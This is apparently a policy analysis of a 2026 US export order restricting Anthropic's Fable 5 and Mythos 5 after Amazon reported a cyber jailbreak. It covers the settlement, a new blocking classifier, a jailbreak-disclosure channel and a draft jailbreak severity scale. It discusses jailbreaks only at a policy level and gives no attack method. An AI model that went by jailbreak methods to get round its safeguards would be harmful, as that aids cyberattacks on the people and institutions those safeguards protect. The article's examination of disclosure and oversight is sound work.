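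Neither side denied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month, and Anthropic repeated the point on the day of the order. The company wanted Congress to create a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Kessler told the committee that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and that the law did not require them to.

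### Why the order singled out foreigners

Nationality was a poor way to decide who could use Fable if the danger was that anyone could jailbreak it. The rule would have let an American criminal keep using the model while barring a Canadian engineer who worked on Anthropic's safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign employees might shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

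The order makes more sense as a response to the danger Lutnick named in the letter, foreign military intelligence. Unnamed sources support this reading. Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, after Anthropic added organisations to its Mythos access list.

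But a concern about spies does not explain the breadth of the order either. The military-intelligence rule covers a set list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. In practice the order also affected Americans, because many companies had built Fable into their own software, and a foreign employee could use the model through that software without opening an Anthropic account.

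Evaluators could have estimated how much more a skilled intelligence service could do with Fable than with the models it already had. Establishing whether a Chinese group had used Mythos required investigators with access to Anthropic's logs and to secret intelligence. Neither inquiry could settle whether hindering Chinese spies justified taking a defensive tool away from Britain's hospitals or Japan's banks.

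### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The settlement therefore made Fable slightly less useful to its users, although Anthropic still maintained that the original method gave attackers no help they could not get elsewhere.

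Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. According to DW, Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, linked the lifting of the controls to commitments by Anthropic, including one to look for security problems proactively. In public, Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

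Outsiders cannot tell which of these changes mattered most. The classifier dealt with the jailbreak. Most of the promises concerned later releases and gave the government something it had wanted since before Fable's launch. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the executive order of 2 June.

Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with the company. They may also tell other developers whose models have the same weakness, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

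### A common scale for jailbreaks

In June no agreed scale existed for how serious a jailbreak was, so "narrow" and "grave" could describe the same finding. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
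- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the result is 0. Evaluators may raise a level if they think the formula understates the danger, but may not lower it.

If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's finding would initially score 0 on the scale, because weaker models could do everything Amazon reported. An official who thought the method might work on harder targets could give it a higher score. Both sides would then have known to test the method on harder targets, though the scale alone would not have settled their disagreement.

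The baseline for the first score moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. That is sensible for a single old flaw, but over many releases it allows gradual drift, as any moving baseline does.

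The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, released a similar scheme in November. It scores the same four features from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scheme before then. So six months after the dispute, the industry had only a draft standard, written by AI companies. A government that adopted the scheme would still have to choose the score at which a developer must withdraw a model.

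### Whether better evidence would have ended the dispute

One could read the episode as a failure to share evidence. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and the controls ended after the two sides examined the report together. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for evaluating security risks and choosing proportionate remedies. With such a process, Amazon's report would have gone to CAISI, which could have repeated the tests on other models over a weekend and sent both sides the results. Anthropic might then have fixed a minor fault while Fable stayed online.

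This is convincing about the jailbreak but less so about the rest of the conflict, because much of the relevant evidence was available early and did not end the dispute. Anthropic's experts were meeting officials within days, but by 16 June the talks had failed. Willison quotes an Axios passage in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The unnamed source may not have spoken for the people who made the decision, and Hegseth did not sign the letter, but neither remark suggests that the government was only waiting for better data.

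The government's treatment of Mythos 5 is the clearest sign that it was concerned about more than the jailbreak. Anthropic had given its Glasswing partners a version with fewer cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. The government restricted it anyway, then restored access first to American organisations it had approved. Officials could not have learned which organisations to trust by testing Fable further.
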